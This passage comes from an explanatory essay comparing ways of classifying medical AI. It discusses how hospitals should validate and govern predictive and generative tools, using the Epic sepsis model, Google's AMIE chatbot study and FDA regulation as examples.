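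They argue that the evidence and oversight a tool needs should depend on what is at stake for the patient. More is at stake when a chatbot decides whether someone with chest pain needs help than when a program moves an urgent scan up a radiologist's list. The radiologist will eventually read every scan, but the person with chest pain may stay at home if the chatbot is wrong.

This is a sensible way for a doctor to think about a tool, but the categories are less purely functional than they sound. "Generative" describes how a system produces its output, and it is a category because language models can hallucinate. The categories also overlap. The examples include a triage chatbot under generative AI and a symptom checker under patient-facing AI, although a patient might not notice any difference between the two.

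Abdelqader and colleagues want clinicians to remember one technical idea, that AI learns patterns from its training data. They say that everything important about a tool follows from this, including where it fails. This is close to the argument for the three epochs, although it leaves out systems whose rules people wrote by hand.

### One AI scribe in five schemes

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had shortness of breath and a sore calf since a long flight. An AI scribe listens, drafts the note and the bill, and suggests that she may have a blood clot in her lung. The doctor reads everything before signing. The schemes classify this scribe as follows.

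| Scheme | Where the scribe belongs | What this reveals | What this hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | AI 3.0 | It can invent a symptom, and its maker can add tasks by changing an instruction | Which of its tasks could harm the patient |
| Liu and Peltz | AI 3.0, or arguably AI 4.0 if several agents debate the diagnosis | Whether the system checks its own work | Whether those checks catch real errors |
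| Kantor | Probably not an agent, unless it goes on to order the scan and follow up the result | How much it does between instructions | How accurate the note is |
| Angus and colleagues | Hybrid | It affects both care and income, and tools like it have had little evaluation | How it produces its errors |
| Abdelqader and colleagues | Generative, although the suggestion is also diagnostic | A person has to review its fluent text | That it also writes the bill |

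The schemes differ most when the product changes. If the scribe at first wrote only notes and its maker added the diagnoses in an update, it would be AI 3.0 both before and after. The epoch does explain why the change was easy, since the maker may have needed only a new instruction. Under Abdelqader and colleagues' second scheme, which is modelled on traffic lights, the update would move the scribe from green to yellow. A summary for a clinician to review is green and needs only ordinary professional checks. Diagnostic suggestions are yellow, and the hospital should test them on its own patients and keep a record that it can audit.

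None of the five labels would draw a buyer's attention to speech recognition. The scribe has to turn speech into text before it can write a note, and Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review that raised questions about how well such systems transcribe speakers of different races and dialects. If the scribe transcribes "sore calf" as "sore cough", the note omits the leg symptom and may no longer suggest a clot.

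## Does a system's epoch tell a hospital how to test and govern it?

A hospital that wants to buy a scribe like this has to decide what to test before doctors start using it and what to monitor afterwards. Howell and colleagues expect the epochs to help with such decisions. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), three researchers in Taiwan, use a simpler division for this purpose in *From principles to practice*. They separate predictive AI, which produces a risk or a category, from generative AI, which produces text such as summaries and draft notes. They argue that the two fail in different ways and need different checks. Their hospital, Chi Mei Medical Center, runs one tool of each kind for its dialysis patients.

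### Checks for predictive tools

The predictive tool warns staff that a patient's blood pressure may drop too far during dialysis. Every 15 minutes, it estimates the risk that the systolic pressure (the upper figure) will fall below 90 in the next hour. Defining the event and the time limit is one of the checks, because without them nobody can judge whether a prediction was right.

Calibration means the stated risks match what happens. If the tool estimates a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the drop. If only 10 do, the tool overstates the risk by a factor of two, even if it ranks the patients in the right order.

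The threshold is the score at which the tool raises an alert. Chi Mei's is 0.35511, which gave a sensitivity and a specificity of 85.8% on the test data. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common the drops are. If 50 of every 1,000 predictions came before a drop, the tool would catch 43 of the 50 and raise 135 false alarms, so about one alert in four would be right. If drops were four times as common, 60% of the alerts would be right with the same model and threshold. The dashboard also rescales the scores so that the threshold appears as 0.50. This gives staff a simple line to watch, but a nurse who reads 0.50 as a 50% chance of a drop could be badly wrong.

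Subgroup checks can reveal groups of patients for whom a tool performs worse than it does on average. A tool that catches 180 of 200 cases has a sensitivity of 90%, but it might have caught 171 of 180 cases among younger patients and only 9 of 20 among older ones.

Drift is a change in performance after the tool goes live, often because the patients or the way staff treat them have changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients for whom a sepsis model raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many. Some of the rise was to be expected, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers didn't measure whether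 the alerts were right, but staff had 43% more of them to deal with, even though the number of patients fell by about a third.

### Checks for generative tools

Chi Mei's generative tool has supported doctors on their dialysis rounds since April 2024, but it has not had a prospective clinical validation. Liu and colleagues list the checks such a service should have, but they don't claim that Chi Mei's has all of them.

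Reviewers check for made-up content by comparing each statement with the patient's record. Suppose they read 50 notes of 20 statements each and find 10 made-up statements. That is 1% of the statements, but if each is in a different note, a fifth of the notes contain something false. A doctor would probably want to know the share of notes affected.

Prompt sensitivity means the answer changes with the wording of the request. A hospital could word the same question in two ways and test both on the same 100 patients. If both wordings produce correct answers for 84 patients, and each produces correct answers for 6 more that the other gets wrong, each scores 90%. The hospital would not be able to tell from these scores that the wording determined whether the answer was correct for 12 patients.

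The third check is whether the linked sources support the summary's statements. If a summary has 40 statements with links, and 38 links lead to real documents but only 34 of those documents support the statements, the tool's score for sources is 34 out of 40, or 85%.

Liu and colleagues add that the tool should label its text as a draft and refuse to write when it has too little information, and that a clinician should confirm anything that goes into the medical record.

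All this supports the boundary between AI 2.0 and AI 3.0, but more by argument than by experiment, because the two dialysis tools illustrate the checks without testing them. Liu and colleagues divide tools by what they produce, not by how they learned, so their boundary differs slightly from the one Howell and colleagues drew. If a doctor asks a chatbot for a patient's risk of sepsis as a percentage, the answer needs a calibration check like any other prediction. The list for predictive tools doesn't distinguish AI 1.0 from AI 2.0.

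Baydili and colleagues would object that the more important evidence is the same for every kind of AI. A high score on old records doesn't show that a tool helps anyone. They want prospective tests on representative patients at independent hospitals, followed by studies of whether care improves. Liu and colleagues partly agree, since they list shared needs such as a defined use, version control, incident handling and a way to withdraw the tool. A hospital could reasonably have one approval process with two lists of technical tests.

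### The Epic sepsis alert

The sepsis model in those 24 hospitals comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The model is hard to place in an epoch. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression. A model of this type multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. Because it calculates a probability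 without deep learning, it belongs with the probabilistic models of AI 1.0. But a computer estimated its weights from the records of past patients, whereas doctors chose the numbers in INTERNIST-I.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 38,000 admissions to the university's hospital. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Patient Safety Solutions, a website for hospital safety staff, reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. About 7% of the admissions involved sepsis, so for every 1,000 admissions, the model flagged about 23 of the roughly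 70 patients with sepsis, along with about 158 patients who didn't have it.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results elsewhere were closer to Michigan's on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and arrives at 0.65. Results varied widely, though, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

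Later work offers a likely explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor already suspected an infection, too late to serve as an early warning.

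This failure is typical of a model that learns from data. The link between antibiotics and sepsis was real in the old records, and nobody had entered a mistaken fact, but the link was no help to a doctor who hadn't noticed anything yet. A buyer could in principle have spotted the problem by reading the model's weights, as one would hope to do with AI 1.0, but the model is proprietary.

Epic's second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier trees' errors. That isn't deep learning either. Angus and colleagues classify methods that combine many models as recent advances in AI, separate from traditional statistics. By their account, Epic's update moved the model from one category to the other, although the three-epoch framework doesn't separate them.

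Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable that early. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

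The Epic alert is a difficult case for the claim that the epochs separate risks. The same checks were useful for both versions of the alert, and they are useful for the deep learning system that grades retinal photographs. A hospital that looked up AI 1.0 and asked who had written the alert's rules would have asked the wrong question. Howell and colleagues can reply that they offered only a rule of thumb, and that the alert is clearly not a chatbot. A hospital could repair the framework by moving everything that learns from labelled records into AI 2.0, much as Marano and colleagues did. That seems sensible, but deep learning would then no longer mark the start of the second epoch.

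### A chatbot and a health agent

Howell's third epoch ends with generative models, while Kantor and others want a separate category for systems that act. Two cases from October 2026 give some idea of whether the distinction matters.

AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues describe the design in a March 2026 preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and The Lancet published the study in October. AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. It kept a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of what it still needed to ask. At the end, it told the patient what the problem might be. The patient's doctor could read the conversation before the visit.

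A different doctor watched every chat live by screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop. Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 also saw their doctor. The supervisors stopped none of the chats. That is reassuring, but 100 chats is a small number. If one chat in 50 needed to be stopped, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100.

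Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot hallucinated in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. A doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because a mention of possible cancer had made the patient anxious.

Eight weeks after the visit, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, in the top three for 75% and somewhere on the list for 90%. For about half of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but they found the human plans more practical and better value for money. Many of the patients' doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own, so the two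 sets being compared weren't fully independent.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. Google announced the results in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). In interviews, patients and doctors said encouraging things about AI's effect on their relationship, but with no comparison group it is hard to know how the same visits would have gone without AMIE. The researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

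The change of model during the study is a good argument for version control. Halfway through, the chats became too slow, so Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The results therefore describe two models, and a hospital would want separate results for each.

The second case is a personal health agent, also from Google. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in Nature in which the agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. How serious the gaps are depends on what was missing, since leaving out a reminder to see a doctor could be trivial or fatal. Outperforming Gemini doesn't show that the agent is safe enough to use alone.

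*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), an earlier Google paper, describes how such an agent can work. One part analyses data from wearable devices, another answers medical questions and a third coaches the user towards health goals. If the first part misreads a week of heart rate data, the coach may base a sensible exercise plan on the wrong numbers, and testing each part alone could miss this.

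Mistakes would matter more if a system could prescribe. For example, a clinic might let an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they were made.

The first 100 patients would be too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one patient in 100 received a seriously wrong prescription, there would be a 37% chance that this group included no such case. Among 500 patients, the chance would be below 1%. The second stage would be much more informative if the reviewers noticed the errors, but by then the patient might already be using the cream.

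This imaginary system would need extra controls because it could prescribe, whereas AMIE could only suggest. The short list of drugs and the staged review would make sense whether the software ran on a language model or on hand-written rules. Automated insulin pumps were adjusting doses years before ChatGPT, so acting without a doctor isn't unique to AI 3.0. Baydili and colleagues ask for limited permissions, auditable records, error recovery and a way to reach a human, and a hospital can't work out any of these from the epoch.

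An agent built on a language model still hallucinates, so the label AI 3.0 remains true and useful. But the label gives a hospital only part of what it needs to test and govern the agent. The hospital also needs to write down what the agent may do without human approval.

### What the FDA regulates

In American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. Broadly, to be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. Retinal screening software analyses an image, so it is a device. Some decision support inside electronic records has been outside the FDA's oversight, and Angus and colleagues give this as one reason it is so widely available.

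The more than 1,200 tools that the FDA has cleared were therefore selected by purpose. Two products with the same kind of neural network may face very different rules, so a hospital that knew only a product's epoch couldn't tell which rules applied.

The technology still affects some details of testing and governance. A doctor can review the basis of a recommendation much more easily if it comes from ten written rules than if it comes from a network with millions of weights. The technology also matters when a model changes after approval. Liu and colleagues mention FDA guidance that lets a maker set out planned changes to a device in advance, which is more important for a model that will need retraining than for a fixed formula.

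General-purpose chatbots are the hardest systems to regulate by intended use, because the user chooses the use. A doctor might ask the same model to shorten a letter and then to suggest a drug dose. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by combining rules for high-risk uses, including a requirement for human oversight, with separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

On balance, a product's intended use is a better guide than its epoch to which rules apply, though the epoch helps explain why some products fit those rules badly. Hospitals still need to test a product, whatever its intended use or epoch. Angus and colleagues note that hospitals have to pay for training, maintenance and monitoring as well as the licence for a clinical tool, and that insurers rarely cover these costs. Many hospitals will therefore be tempted to skip testing. In August 2025, four years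 after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.
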